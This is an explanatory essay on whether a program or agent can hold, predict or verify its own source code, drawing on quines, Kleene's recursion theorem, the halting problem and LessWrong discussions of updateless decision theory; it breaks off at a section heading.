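# Can an agent verify from inside that a given program is its own source code?

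## What it means for a program to know itself

Theorists of computation and decision making often treat an agent as a program, a finite text of instructions that a machine carries out. Suppose such a program has a file labelled "your source code" on its disk and must output "yes" if the label is right and "no" if it is wrong. The file might contain the program's exact text, last month's version, or a text with one different character that affects behavior only once a year.

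The case is less contrived than it looks. Wei Dai's essay *Towards a New Decision Theory* starts from an agent that has access to its own source code S and a string of bits X representing all its memories and sensory data, and asks how such an agent should choose. Dai takes the access as given. This leaves open what "access" means and whether the agent could find out that S is its own code. The word "know" blurs these questions because it covers at least four different things, and even a program small enough to check by hand can have some of them without the others.

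### A program of five lines

```
text = read()
n = read()
n = n * 2
n = n + 6
print(n)
```

These five lines are the program's *source code*, the finite text that an interpreter reads. An *interpreter* is the machine or program that carries out the instructions in source code, which does nothing on its own. Each `read()` takes the next item from the input, and each line counts as one step. Suppose the input contains two items. The first is a file labelled "your source code", which contains exactly the five lines above, and the second is the number 5.

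The program's *state* is everything that, given the source code, fixes its next step: the contents of memory, the position in the code and the pending input. At the start memory is empty, the position is line 1 and both items are waiting. After three steps the state is:

- memory: `text` holds the five lines, `n` holds 10
- position: line 4
- pending input: none

Two steps later the program has printed its output, 16. The state changed at every step, but the source code never changed. Dai makes much the same distinction between S, a text that doesn't change, and X, a record that grows.

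A program's *behaviour* is its output for every possible input, with a run that never ends counted as a separate outcome. The behaviour of this program is to print 2n + 6 for any number n, whatever the file contains. Jones (2013), in *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability*, writes ⟦p⟧ for the function that a program p computes, and prints program texts in boxes to distinguish them from functions. In his definitions every program is also data, so one program can take another as its input. That is why the variable `text` can hold a file of code just as `n` can hold 5.

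Jones also requires any general-purpose programming language to have a universal program, a single program *univ* such that

⟦univ⟧(p, d) = ⟦p⟧(d) for every program p and every input d.

A self-interpreter is an interpreter written in the language it interprets. A program *simulates* another when it carries out the other's source code step by step from a given state. A program that does this with its own source code performs a *self-simulation*.

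### Four senses of knowing one's own code

One way a program can know itself is simply to *hold the text* of its own source code, as the five-line program does after its first step. That program got the text from outside, but this isn't necessary. Fenner (2024) points out in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation* that no Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) starts with its own description on its tape, but one can obtain that description in the opening part of its run. A program that produces its own source code without reading it from outside is a quine. Arbital's *Quine*, a short encyclopedia entry, describes it as a program that "knows" its own code. The quotation marks are apt because the construction guarantees only that the program has the text.

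A program can hold its own text without running it. The five lines store `text` but never pass it to an interpreter. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) go beyond programs that only print themselves and construct one that simulates its own source code inside an embedded virtual machine, which is an interpreter built into the program. They use "introspection" to mean a system's capacity to simulate and evaluate its own operations, so a program that only printed its text would not qualify. Running the text adds a difficulty, because a program that must finish simulating its whole run before it can finish that run will never finish.

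Another kind of self-knowledge is *knowing what the text will output*. After three steps, the five-line program has its full source code in memory, but memory does not contain 16, its output for the input 5, and no line of the program computes that number from the text. A person can work it out from the code without running anything, by doubling 5 and adding 6. Running the code on 5 also gives 16, but doesn't show what the program prints for 7. So running a program is neither necessary nor sufficient for knowing its outputs. The algebra is trivial for this program, but for programs in general there may be no method for working out the output from the code, as the halting problem shows.

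In the case of the labelled file, the relevant sense of self-knowledge is *knowing that the text is one's own*. If we change line 4 of the program to `n = n + 7` and give the altered program the same file and number as before, then after three steps `text` holds the original five lines, `n` holds 10, the position is line 4 and no input is pending. The original program was in exactly the same state after three steps. The file's label is right for the original program and wrong for the altered one, but nothing in memory differs. The two runs diverge only at the next step, and one ends with 16 and the other with 17.

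The example is crude because neither program examines the file, but other programs do. Fenner's students have to write one that reads a text and outputs "That's me!" if the text exactly matches the program's source code, and "Nope, not me" if it does not. Jones derives a program of the same kind from Kleene's recursion theorem. These programs do not settle the case of the labelled file, because each compares the incoming text with a copy that it constructs internally, and its answer is reliable only if that copy is accurate. The verification question is whether anything inside the program could confirm that it is.

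One could also try to build the connection between text and machine into the design. *Dalek* (2026) recounts how earlier researchers on computational reflection asked how a description connects to a running machine. Greiner and Lenat's 1980 system RLL expressed every component in the same formalism as ordinary knowledge, so modifying the description modified the system. The five-line program has no such connection. Overwriting `text` with unrelated text after the first step still gives an output of 16.

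### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem asks for one procedure that determines, for any program and any input, whether the run will ever end. No such procedure exists. Strachey (1965) gave the proof in a letter to *The Computer Journal*; Alan Turing had once explained it to him in a railway carriage, and he had forgotten the details. Suppose a function T returns "true" for every program that eventually stops and "false" for every program that does not. Then write this program:

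```
P:  if T(P) is true, loop forever
    otherwise, stop
```

If T(P) is true, P loops forever. If T(P) is false, P stops. Either way T is wrong about P, so T cannot exist.

Strachey's P refers to itself by name, which may seem to assume the point in dispute, that programs can contain themselves. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives a version without the name. Its program q takes any program p as input, uses the supposed procedure to determine whether p halts on input p, and then does the opposite. When q is run on itself, it halts if and only if it does not halt. Hamkins and Nenu find neither the halting problem nor this argument in Turing's 1936 paper, which textbooks usually credit with the result. They trace the argument to Stephen Kleene's 1952 book and the term "halting problem" to Martin Davis's 1958 book. They still think a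 qualified credit to Turing is reasonable, because he proved that an equivalent problem is undecidable.

Rice's theorem, from Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 doctoral dissertation, extends the result beyond halting. It states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given non-trivial property, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. Suppose an algorithm could tell from any program's text whether the program prints 2n + 6 for every number n. For any program a and input i, we could write a new program that first runs a on i, discards the result, and then prints 2n + 6 for its own input n. The new program has the property if and only if a halts on i, so the algorithm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The theorem does not cover properties of the text itself, such as whether it contains a multiplication sign, which anyone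 can check by reading the text once.

Both theorems rule out a single method that works for all programs, but some individual programs can still be understood, such as the five-line program, which only requires knowing how to double a number. The theorems also don't cover machines with finite memory, because a deterministic one that receives no new input must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. This is little help in practice, since a memory of a million bits has 2^1,000,000 possible contents.

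### Same text or same behaviour

Now replace lines 3 and 4 of the program with these:

```
n = n + 3
n = n * 2
```

Since 2(n + 3) = 2n + 6, the output is the same for every number. The text is different, and so is the state along the way. With 5 as input, `n` holds 8 instead of 10 after three steps. If the file labelled "your source code" contained this version, the label's accuracy would depend on whether "the same program" means the same text or the same behaviour.

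Neither standard matches what people ordinarily mean by the phrase. Doubrovinski (2025), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, considers sameness of behaviour too coarse, because it equates a fast algorithm for a network problem with a brute-force search that reaches the same answers far more slowly. He considers sameness of text too strict, because adding a comment or a blank space breaks it. Kavvos (2017), in *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion*, places a standard halfway between them, which counts two programs as equal if they give the same results and use comparable resources. He puts computer viruses at the strict end. Some of them react to patterns in the code they encounter, regardless of what that code does.

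Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) that no equivalence relation on programs captures the idea of "the same algorithm", partly because people can reasonably disagree about particular pairs. If they are right, this scale has no natural point at which two texts begin to express the same algorithm. Doubrovinski instead measures the distance between two texts. He allows only rewriting rules that preserve the behaviour of every program, and defines the distance as the complexity of the most complex rule needed on the easiest route from one text to the other. He proves that for any computable function, there are texts that compute it and are arbitrarily far apart.

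If the label on the file is correct, the file contains the text of the agent's own program. An agent that only wanted to predict its own choices could use any program that behaves the same way. But this weaker claim, that two programs behave alike, is harder to check, because by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide it for arbitrary pairs of programs. An algorithm can compare two texts character by character, but the agent has only the file and lacks an independent copy of the code its interpreter is running.

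### Four views and three disputed points

There are four main views on whether an agent could know its own source code:

- Complete self-knowledge is impossible, because an agent that had it could simulate itself, the simulation would do the same, and the nesting would never end.
- A program can contain its entire source code and compute with it, as quines and Kleene's recursion theorem show.
- A program can contain its source code but cannot verify from inside that the text is its own.
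- A machine that has knowledge can know its own code, or know that whatever it knows is true, but not both.

Their defenders disagree about whether an agent can predict its own output only by simulating itself. They also disagree about whether evidence of which program is running could come from the program's behaviour or from an outside device that reads its code, and about whether an agent needs to know its own source code to make decisions.

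## The case that complete self-knowledge leads to an infinite regress

Anyone who has a program's source code and its state can work out what the program will do next by carrying out the instructions one at a time. The argument against complete self-knowledge applies this to an agent that carries out its own instructions:

1. An agent that knows itself completely has its exact source code and its exact state, which together are enough to simulate it.
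2. The agent runs that simulation to the end before it acts.
3. The simulated agent has the same code and starts from the same state, so it does the same, and so does the agent simulated inside it.
4. No level can finish before the level inside it has finished, and there is no innermost level.

The agent therefore never acts, and defenders of the argument conclude that no agent can know itself completely. The unending nesting is called the *self-simulation regress*.

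### A model that would have to contain itself

The argument often appears as a claim about models, without any mention of running a simulation. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an article on what it would mean to build a learning agent that is part of the physical world, begins with a character called Alexei playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. He is outside the game, so his model of it can be as detailed as his brain allows. An embedded agent is part of the world it models, so its model has to fit inside that world. A complete model would have to include the agent, and therefore the model itself.

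Rob Bensinger's *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (2013), based on notes by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that complete self-representation leads to an infinite regress. It describes an imaginary agent called Cai that tries to predict a sequence of colours. Cai believes that its world is a grid of nine tiles, each white, black or gray, and that it is the black tile in the middle. A tile with three possible states can't do the computing that Cai does, so Cai's picture of itself leaves almost everything out. Bensinger adds in a footnote that this shouldn't surprise us, since "An agent cannot explicitly represent itself in its totality". It would have to represent itself representing itself, and so on forever.

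One commenter called this "obviously false", arguing that an agent's model can include an exact description of the agent by "simple quining". Another answered that a quine prints only the source code and leaves out the machine's main memory, its voltages and the contents of its registers, which are small stores inside the processor for the values in use. The commenter Shminux thought this objection would count against any self-representation, since every description stops at some level and even a model of the quarks would fail such a strict standard.

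Shminux's reply deals with the voltages but not the memory. As long as the hardware works, a program's next step depends only on its code and its state, so a description can omit the voltages and still predict the program perfectly. But two runs of the same code can do different things if their memory contents differ. The commenter who had brought up the registers gave the example of a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers learned from data. To find out why a particular network failed at some task, one has to examine the trained network in memory, because the code only gives the rules by which its artificial neurons work and learn.

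One participant proposed that the agent could also describe its memory if it ran on dedicated hardware with nothing else on it, where the program could recover any of its past states by simulating itself up to that point. Someone asked whether this would also require a record of all input from the environment, and the proposer replied that there would be no input. Another participant pointed out that programs can easily read their own variables. That is true, but Bensinger's footnote is about describing the whole agent, and an agent that can look up any part of itself on demand may still not contain a description of the whole at one moment.

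A commenter in the thread restates the footnote in terms of maps. If one corner of a map shows the entire map in perfect detail, that corner must contain a still smaller map, and so on. The commenter suggests two ways to avoid this regress. The corner could show less, for instance only the source code, or the agent could build an exact external replica of itself and consult that.

### Counting the states

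Counting gives a similar limit without the infinite nesting of the maps. Suppose a machine with 1,000 bits of memory sets aside 900 of them for a description of all 1,000. The memory has 2^1000 possible states, but the 900 bits can hold only 2^900 different descriptions. Whatever scheme we use to read them, each description specifies a single state of the memory. So at most 2^900 of the machine's states can contain a correct description of themselves, which is one in 2^100, or roughly one in 10^30.

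Setting aside 999 of the 1,000 bits for the description would raise the share of states that describe themselves perfectly to at most half. If all 1,000 bits were used, every state would describe itself perfectly, in the sense that anything is a perfect copy of itself, but no memory would remain for using the description.

The counting argument rules out a scheme that describes the machine correctly in every state, but a scheme can still work for some states. If the scheme is to read the 900 bits unchanged and append 100 zeros, every state whose last 100 bits are zero contains a correct description of itself, and the machine could enter such a state by setting those bits to zero. Compression extends this to other states. No scheme can shorten every possible memory, but a memory that repeats one pattern thousands of times has a very short description, and an agent only needs a scheme that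 works for the states it is likely to be in.

A machine can also keep exact records of its past. If it has used only 400 of its 1,000 bits, it can copy those 400 into unused space. Copying changes the memory, so the finished record describes a past state. The commenter with the neural network said the same about snapshots, and added that the difference probably wouldn't matter for most purposes.

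The count also isn't an argument against storing source code, which can be much shorter than the memory its program uses. The five-line program from the previous section has 53 characters, including spaces and line breaks. At 8 bits per character, it takes up 424 bits, so the 1,000-bit machine could store all of it with 576 bits left over. The stored copy also doesn't go out of date, unlike a record of the state.

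*Ask LW*, a question on the forum LessWrong, describes a looser version of the memory argument. In an argument with the author, a religious friend held that a physical system can't fully understand itself, because it would need its own resources to do the understanding. The author proposed adding a much larger "co-brain" that perceives everything the original brain does, then a co-co-brain that perceives the co-brain, and so on without limit. This accepts the regress rather than stopping it, because the newest brain is always unobserved.

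A commenter suggested that a single quining system would be enough, without a stack. Another granted that no physical system can simulate itself at full resolution, but didn't think understanding required such a simulation. The gas laws describe a gas without tracking its particles, and this commenter thought most people would find more understanding in them than in a complete simulation.

A description also needn't spell out everything it describes. *A Self-Embedded Probabilistic Model*, a post about agents that model a world containing themselves, relies on lazy evaluation, in which a program stores a rule and computes particular values only on request. For example, the rule "even positions hold 0 and odd positions hold 1" defines an infinite sequence in one line. In the same way, a small model can represent a world larger than itself, including a world that contains the model. But when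 the agent queries the model, some queries may have no computable answer, and others may take longer to answer than the agent has to decide.

### Why the simulation never finishes

Suppose now that memory is unlimited and the agent sets out to simulate its whole run. Let the run take T steps in total. The agent spends k steps on starting up, for instance on fetching its code, where k is at least 1. After that, each simulated step costs c real steps, where c is at least 1, because an interpreter has to do some work for every instruction it carries out. If the run is to contain a finished simulation of itself, the simulation must cover all T steps, and so

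T ≥ k + cT.

But k + cT is at least 1 + T, which is more than T, so no finite T satisfies the inequality. A faster machine doesn't help, because it takes the same number of steps in less time. The agent would need c below 1, which means skipping steps, and then it would no longer be simulating itself step by step.

Take c = 10 and k = 50. After 1,000,000 steps of the real run, the nested simulations have got this far:

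| Run | Steps completed |
|---|---|
| Real run | 1,000,000 |
| First simulation | 99,995 |
| Second simulation | 9,994 |
| Third simulation | 994 |
| Fourth simulation | 94 |
| Fifth simulation | 4 |

The fifth simulation is still starting up, so there is no sixth yet. The sixth begins once the real run has completed 5,555,550 steps, and the seventh at 55,555,550. The stack of simulations is finite at every moment and gains a level each time the run gets about ten times longer. The first simulation never catches up with the real run, because the run is always about ten times as long as the part it has simulated.

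This also makes self-simulation a poor way to predict anything. At step 1,000,000 the agent learns what it did at step 99,995, which it could have recorded at the time with much less computation. Still, the simulation of those 99,995 steps is finished and accurate. An agent can simulate part of its own run, and the inequality only rules out a finished simulation of the whole run.

### A program that contradicts its own prediction

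A program that predicts itself and then does the opposite seems to threaten something worse than an endless run:

```
D:  simulate D until it stops
    if the simulated D printed "yes", print "no"
    otherwise, print "yes"
```

If D prints "yes", then the simulated D, being the same program, also printed "yes", so D should have printed "no". By the same reasoning, if D prints "no", it should have printed "yes". Either output would be a contradiction. But D has to finish simulating itself before it reaches its second line, and the inequality shows that it can't. So D runs forever and prints nothing, which is consistent.

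D would run forever even if it didn't contradict its simulated copy. Suppose we change the program so that it prints whatever the copy printed. Either answer would then be consistent, but the program still never prints one, because it never gets past its first line.

Strachey's program P looks much like D, but P uses a halting test that is only assumed to exist, and the contradiction refutes that assumption. D uses only an interpreter, and interpreters do exist, so there is no assumption to refute. A contrary agent does, however, rule out a predictor that always answers, always tells the agent its answer beforehand and is always right.

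David Wolpert, a physics-trained computer scientist, proved a much more general result. Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All* explains it with Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the position and velocity of every particle and computes the future from them. Suppose the demon is part of the universe it predicts and is asked whether its answer to this question will be something other than "yes". Both "yes" and "no" are false. This is true even if the demon has unlimited computing power, so the limit isn't caused by slow simulation. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson commented that a constraint of this kind had always seemed pretty obvious to him, but that it's often useful to spell out the assumptions behind an idea.

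The demon can't answer a question about its own answer, but a bystander could settle it by watching what the demon did. This failure isn't evidence that the demon lacks a description of itself, because D can't report its own output either, even though its source code is only three lines long.

### An agent too large for its own hypotheses

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has applied a version of the argument to learning agents. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the host, Daniel Filan, asked her why an agent can't have a perfect model of itself. She mentioned the infinite loop and the agent that hears a prediction and does the opposite, then gave a reason based on computational complexity, the amount of computing a task requires. A learning agent searches for the true description of the world within a set of possible descriptions, called its *hypothesis space*. It has to work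 with all of these hypotheses, so each must require less computing than the agent as a whole. The agent is therefore "too big to fit into its own hypothesis space".

Suppose an agent has 1,000 hypotheses, each a program that takes a million steps to make a prediction, and runs them all before every decision. The agent then needs at least a billion steps per decision. A hypothesis that reproduced the agent's own computation would also need at least a billion steps, a thousand times as many as any hypothesis in the set takes. Letting each hypothesis run for a billion steps doesn't solve the problem, because the agent would then need a trillion.

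The agent's source code may still be tiny. It needs little more than an instruction to generate the hypotheses one after another, run each for a million steps and rely on those that have predicted best so far. The limit in Kosoy's argument is on how much of its own computation an agent can reproduce in the time it has. Even this limit has exceptions, because if the agent's billion steps happened to end in the same decision every time, a hypothesis needing very little computation would predict that decision correctly.

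Kosoy treats the missing self-model as a special case of non-realizability, where none of an agent's hypotheses describes the real world exactly. She and Alex Appel developed a mathematical framework for non-realizability called infra-Bayesianism, which allows a hypothesis to describe only some features of the world. In her example, the world is an infinite sequence of bits, and the hypothesis is that every second bit is zero, with the others left unspecified. A hypothesis about the agent itself could be partial in the same way and still be correct.

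### The premise that carries the weight

The argument started by assuming that the agent knows its exact code and its exact state. A counting argument shows that a machine can't, in general, hold a full description of its present state, but the agent can use its starting state instead. For the five-line program, the starting state and the code together take fewer than 1,000 bits, and they determine everything the program will do.

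Once the agent starts to simulate its whole run before acting, a regress follows. The simulated agent has the same code and state, so it starts a simulation too, and so on. The inequality shows that none of these simulations can finish. The argument therefore depends on the premise that the agent runs the simulation to the end before it acts, but an agent can have its own code without doing this.

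A defender of the regress argument could reply that an agent which hasn't worked out what its code does lacks *complete* knowledge of itself. That is a reasonable use of the word, but the knowledge the agent lacks is then about its outputs. The argument gives no reason to think the agent can't have the text of its code.

The five-line program never runs the text it holds, and it stops. Suppose we add a line that runs the stored text from the starting state to the end, and update the file to match. The new program also holds its full text after one step, but it never stops.

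## The case that a program can contain its own source code

The five-line program got its text from a file that someone had prepared. Without the file, it would have to produce the text from what it already contains. The obvious method is to write the text into the program and print it. In the programming language Python, this line prints three letters:

```
print('abc')
```

The output is `abc`, but the program is nine characters longer than that. So we put the whole program between quotation marks and print it:

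```
print("print('abc')")
```

The new program prints the first one, but it is again nine characters longer than its output. Quoting the new program produces a third, even longer one. The text between the quotation marks is always shorter than the program around it, so this method never produces a program that prints itself.

*go forth*, an article on self-replication, gives a version of the map within a map in which an architect drawing a perfect blueprint of their own studio has to include a miniature of the blueprint. If the architect leaves it out, the builders end up with a blank space where the blueprint had been. *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* describes the difficulty as one of timing. To build a machine that outputs its own description, we seem to need the description, and therefore the machine, in advance.

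### One text used twice

The architect could instead leave the space blank and write in it "put a copy of this sheet here". A quine works in the same way. Here is one in Python:

```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

The program has two instructions, separated by a semicolon. The first stores a text of 16 characters under the name `s`. The second prints the result of `s%s`. In Python, a percent sign between a text and a value inserts the value into the text, so `'n=%r'%5` gives `n=5`. The marker `%r` shows where the value goes, and if the value is itself a text, Python inserts it with quotation marks around it. A double sign `%%` becomes a single percent sign. In `s%s`, Python inserts the stored text into itself:

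1. Python starts with the stored text: `s=%r;print(s%%s)`
2. It replaces `%r` with the stored text in quotation marks: `s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%%s)`
3. It turns the last `%%` into `%`: `s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)`

The result is the program's own 31-character source code. Python goes through the stored text once and doesn't look for markers in the copy it inserts, so the `%r` and `%%` in that copy stay as they are. If Python did replace them, each `%r` would insert another copy with another `%r`, and the text would grow forever.

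The 16 characters serve as a pattern for the program's instructions and also appear in the output as a quotation. The mathematician John von Neumann had used the same idea in the 1940s to design a machine that builds copies of itself. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, describes the machine's three parts: a unit that builds whatever machine a tape describes, a unit that copies tapes, and a unit that controls the other two. The tape describes these three units but doesn't need to describe itself, because the copying unit duplicates it without interpreting it.

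Zhang and colleagues match the two designs part by part, using the same quine with a different variable name. The expression that fills in the pattern corresponds to the building unit, `%r` to the copying unit, and the print instruction to the control unit.

### The recursion theorem and its proof

A program that can rebuild its text can do other things with it besides printing. The logician Stephen Kleene proved the general result, the *recursion theorem*, in 1938. For every computable function f(x, y), there is a program e such that

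⟦e⟧(y) = f(e, y) for every input y.

Kavvos suggests reading the first argument of f as code and the second as data. For any task f that takes a program text and some data y, the theorem provides a program that takes y and performs the task on its own text and y. If the task never finishes for some y, the program never finishes on that y either.

The proof uses another of Kleene's results, the *s-m-n theorem*, by which we can fix some of a program's inputs in advance. The letters m and n stand for the number of inputs we fix and the number we leave open, and here both are 1. There is a computable function S that takes the text of a two-input program p and a value a, and returns the text of a one-input program that behaves like p with a already filled in:

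⟦S(p, a)⟧(y) = ⟦p⟧(a, y).

Take this program, which adds two numbers:

```
a = read()
n = read()
print(a + n)
```

S fixes the first input at 3 by replacing the first line with `a = 3`. It edits the program's text without running it. Jones constructs S in much the same way, by removing a variable from the list of inputs and adding an instruction that assigns it a value.

The proof of the recursion theorem has three steps.

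1. Given f, consider the function f(S(x, x), y). It takes a program text x, fixes the first input of x to be x itself, and passes the resulting text to f together with y. Since S and f are computable, so is this function, and some program p computes it. So ⟦p⟧(x, y) = f(S(x, x), y).
2. Let e be S(p, p). This is the program p with its own text filled in as its first input.
3. Run e on any input y:

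⟦e⟧(y) = ⟦S(p, p)⟧(y) = ⟦p⟧(p, y) = f(S(p, p), y) = f(e, y).

The first and last equalities hold because e is S(p, p). The second follows from the s-m-n theorem, and the third follows from the description of p in step 1, with p in place of x.

We can write p completely before e exists, since p only mentions a variable x, so the construction isn't circular. The program e then contains the text of p and computes its own text from it when it runs. *Computer Viruses* (2019), which uses the theorem to construct self-replicating programs, explains that we can't hardcode a program's finished text into the program, but we can include an algorithm that does the hardcoding. In the Python quine, the 16 stored characters correspond to p, the expression `s%s` corresponds to S(p, p), and the task f is printing.

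Moschovakis (2010), in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, notes that Kleene stated and proved the theorem in two lines at the end of a section of a short paper. When students asked how he had found the proof, Kleene said he had just "fiddled around" with the s-m-n theorem. Moschovakis also discusses eighteen results in which the theorem plays an important role, so it has uses beyond programs that print themselves.

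Jones points out that the proof doesn't require e to contain an interpreter. He carries out the construction in a tiny language with no loops or tests, in which a program can only assign values, take data apart and put data together. Every program in this language stops after a fixed number of steps, so the opening part of e, which rebuilds the text of the whole program, does too.

### Putting the text to use

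To get a program that prints its own length, we let f(x, y) be the number of characters in x. In Python we only have to add `len`, which counts characters, in both halves of the quine:

```
s='s=%r;print(len(s%%s))';print(len(s%s))
```

This prints 41, which is the program's length in characters. A program can also print its correct length without having its text. `print(8)` has eight characters and prints 8, but only because someone counted them beforehand, and a single extra space would make the output wrong. The longer program computes the number from its text. If we add an instruction to it, we also have to add the instruction to the stored text, but the program then prints the correct new length without anyone counting.

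Fenner uses the fact that a program can compute its own length to prove that no procedure can list infinitely many programs that are each the shortest possible for what they do. Suppose such a procedure existed. We could write a program R that runs the procedure until it lists a program longer than R, and then does whatever that program does. R would be a shorter program with the same behaviour, so the listed program could not have been the shortest.

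A program can also analyse its text without running it. This one checks whether its source code contains a multiplication sign, which Python writes as an asterisk:

```
s='s=%r;print(chr(42) in s%%s)';print(chr(42) in s%s)
```

Here `chr(42)` produces an asterisk from its code number. The program correctly outputs `False`. If we had typed the asterisk itself into the search, the program would have contained one and the correct output would have been `True`. A program that examines its own text also examines the code that does so, which is harmless as long as the stored text includes that code.

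Fenner gives a more ambitious example, which uses a fixed formal system of mathematics with axioms and rules for proofs. A program R goes through all possible texts one by one and checks whether any of them is a proof, in that system, that R never stops on the empty input. If it finds one, it stops. R needs its own description to formulate the statement to be proved, but it never runs that description, and each check takes a finite time.

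If R found a proof that it never stops, it would stop, and the system would have proved something false. So if the system proves only truths, R searches forever, and the statement that R never stops is true but has no proof in the system. This is a version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931. R runs forever because it has an unlimited number of texts to check, not because of any nesting.

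### What this answers in the regress argument

The quine answers the version of the regress argument that is about descriptions. The 31-character program contains a 16-character text, which has the two-character marker `%r` where the next copy would have to go, so there is no third level. The program reconstructs its full text when needed instead of storing it, and the result is finite.

Jones's construction requires some duplication. The finished program contains the instructions for the task and for the text editing, together with a quoted text that contains both again. A program of a million characters would therefore grow to a little over two million, which may be inconvenient but is still finite.

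The version about simulations is different, because the recursion theorem allows tasks that lead to a regress. Let f be the task of running the program x on the input y. The theorem then provides a program that runs itself on its own input, and Fenner asks students to work out what it does. If we build it as in the proof, it tries to simulate its whole run and never finishes. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by limiting the simulation to at most T steps. They also need the limit because the version of the theorem they use applies only to operations that always finish.

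### The interpreter outside the text

Fenner mentions an 80-character quine in C that works only if the printing function `printf` is available without an extra line to load it. Every quine has some condition of this kind. The 31-character Python program is a quine only because of how Python treats `%r`, `%%` and `print`. If an interpreter were just like Python except that `print` reversed every text before displaying it, the same program would still rebuild its text correctly in memory, but it would output that text backwards.

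People on an internet forum once argued about whether a quine leaves out part of its own definition. One had cited quines as programs that know their full source code. Another objected that something has to interpret the code, so the description is never complete. The objector pointed out that a one-line quine in Haskell didn't include the code for `putStrLn`, the function that does the printing. The reply was that a quine could include that code, and even an entire Linux operating system, and that the only trouble would be handling a source file of several gigabytes.

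The objector still held that even if the quine included the definitions of all its functions, the hardware would do the processing, and that extending the description further would eventually lead to questions about the physical universe. Another participant replied that every program runs on a machine, whether that is a processor, an abstract model or the laws of nature, and that a program can know its source code in terms of the commands its interpreter accepts.

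That reply seems right about source code. If source code is the text that an interpreter reads, then the Haskell quine leaves nothing out, because the definition of `putStrLn` was never part of that text. Including the definition produces a different, longer program, which is also a quine relative to whatever carries out its instructions. We could include the whole interpreter, translated into instructions for the processor, and then the processor would be the interpreter. Even if we added the processor's circuit diagram, a physical processor would still have to run the program.

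The objector is still partly right. To predict its behavior from its source code, an agent would also need to know how its interpreter executes each instruction, and the code alone doesn't specify that.

The objector also argued that a map identical to the territory would leave out the fact that the territory now includes a copy of itself. This is wrong for texts, because the quine includes a stored copy of its pattern and its output includes that copy too.

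An interpreter can also make quining unnecessary. Jones describes a language whose designers added a constant, written as an asterisk, whose value is the text of the running program. The interpreter can supply this text at any time because it already has it. The designers added the constant for speed. When they used Kleene's construction to compute factorials (the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n), the program ran an interpreter on itself at n levels, which took exponential time. With the constant, it took linear time. Jones finds the addition somewhat inelegant. The program also now receives its text from the interpreter instead of computing it.

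### Text without state, and correctness without a check

The recursion theorem shows that a program can compute its own text, but that text does not include the program's current state. If we extend the quine to read a number before it rebuilds its text, the rebuilt text is the same whether the number is 5 or 7.

Zhang and colleagues, writing about language models that modify themselves, require a model's self-description to cover its parameters (the numbers it has learned from data) and the mechanisms that carry out its computations. The description can be compressed, so it needn't list every parameter literally. If the parameters are treated as part of the source code, a quine could include them, but it would still leave out whatever the system later stores in memory while it runs.

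An early objection to the idea of humanlike machines was that humans are self-aware and machines aren't. Fenner replies that the theorem shows how to make a machine self-aware. This seems too strong. The theorem shows how to build a program that computes with a text that is in fact its own. A reader of the proof can see that the text is correct, because e is S(p, p) by construction. The program only carries out the steps, and would do so in the same way if its builder had made a mistake.

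Suppose someone adds an instruction to the end of the 31-character quine and forgets to change the stored text:

```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s);print(7)
```

This program has 40 characters. It inserts the same 16 stored characters into themselves as before and produces the text of the original quine, which is nine characters shorter than the program itself. Then it prints 7. To repair the program, its author would have to add `;print(7)` to the stored text as well. The recursion theorem guarantees that a correct version exists, but not that any given program is one.

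## The case that a self-description cannot be verified from inside

If a programmer adds `;print(7)` to a quine but forgets to update the stored text, the program rebuilds the wrong text. The programmer can find the mistake by comparing the output with the source code, but the program has access only to the stored text, so it isn't obvious how it could find the mistake.

### The exchange on LessWrong

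This question came up in a short exchange on the forum LessWrong, in the comments under *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, a post by the user AlephNeil that was online by 3 August 2010. Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. A UDT agent picks the policy whose adoption by its own algorithm has the best consequences. According to the reference page *Updateless Decision Theory*, such an agent models itself as an algorithm.

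To work out the consequences of a policy, the agent has to account for every place in the world where something runs or predicts its algorithm. Vladimir Nesov, whom AlephNeil credits with the theory alongside Dai, thought each problem statement had to mark these places in advance. Dai replied that he had never intended this. In his examples, S stood for the agent's actual source code, which the agent was supposed to know "via a quining-type trick".

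Another commenter then asked how an agent that knows its source code by quining can know that the code is its own. Someone replied by asking what "you" means in such a question. They said that an agent that already has its code by quining can compare it with any text it receives, but that nothing can be done about a trivial program that answers "yes, it's my source code" to everything. They concluded that we have to assume something about the agent.

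A further comment turned the question into a test. Agent A is told by quining that its source code is S. The task is to build A so that it outputs "yes" if S is its source code, but would output "no" if someone changed S to S′ and left the rest of the agent alone. The commenter who had asked the original question thought this was impossible unless the agent had a "reader oracle", an external device that reads the agent's source code back to it. This seemed to the commenter to answer the question, and the discussion of it ended there.

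The reply that an agent can check a text by comparison doesn't contradict the conclusion that verification is impossible, because the two are about different texts. When a text arrives from outside, the agent can compare it with the copy it already holds. The test changes that copy, so the agent needs something else to compare it with.

Suppose an agent passes the test for every possible S′. Then the rest of the agent, which the test leaves alone, answers "yes" to S and "no" to every other text. Someone with only this part could recover S by trying one text after another until the answer was "yes". So this part is a second description of the agent, even if it doesn't look like one. An agent can therefore pass the test in full only by having a second self-description, and we can also ask how the agent knows that one is correct.

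An agent can rule out some wrong texts with less information about S. If the remaining part stores only the length of S, the agent can reject every S′ of a different length, but it will accept any wrong text of the same length.

The argument in the thread ended here, but a few small programs are enough to work out how much of each side's position is correct.

### A program that recognizes itself

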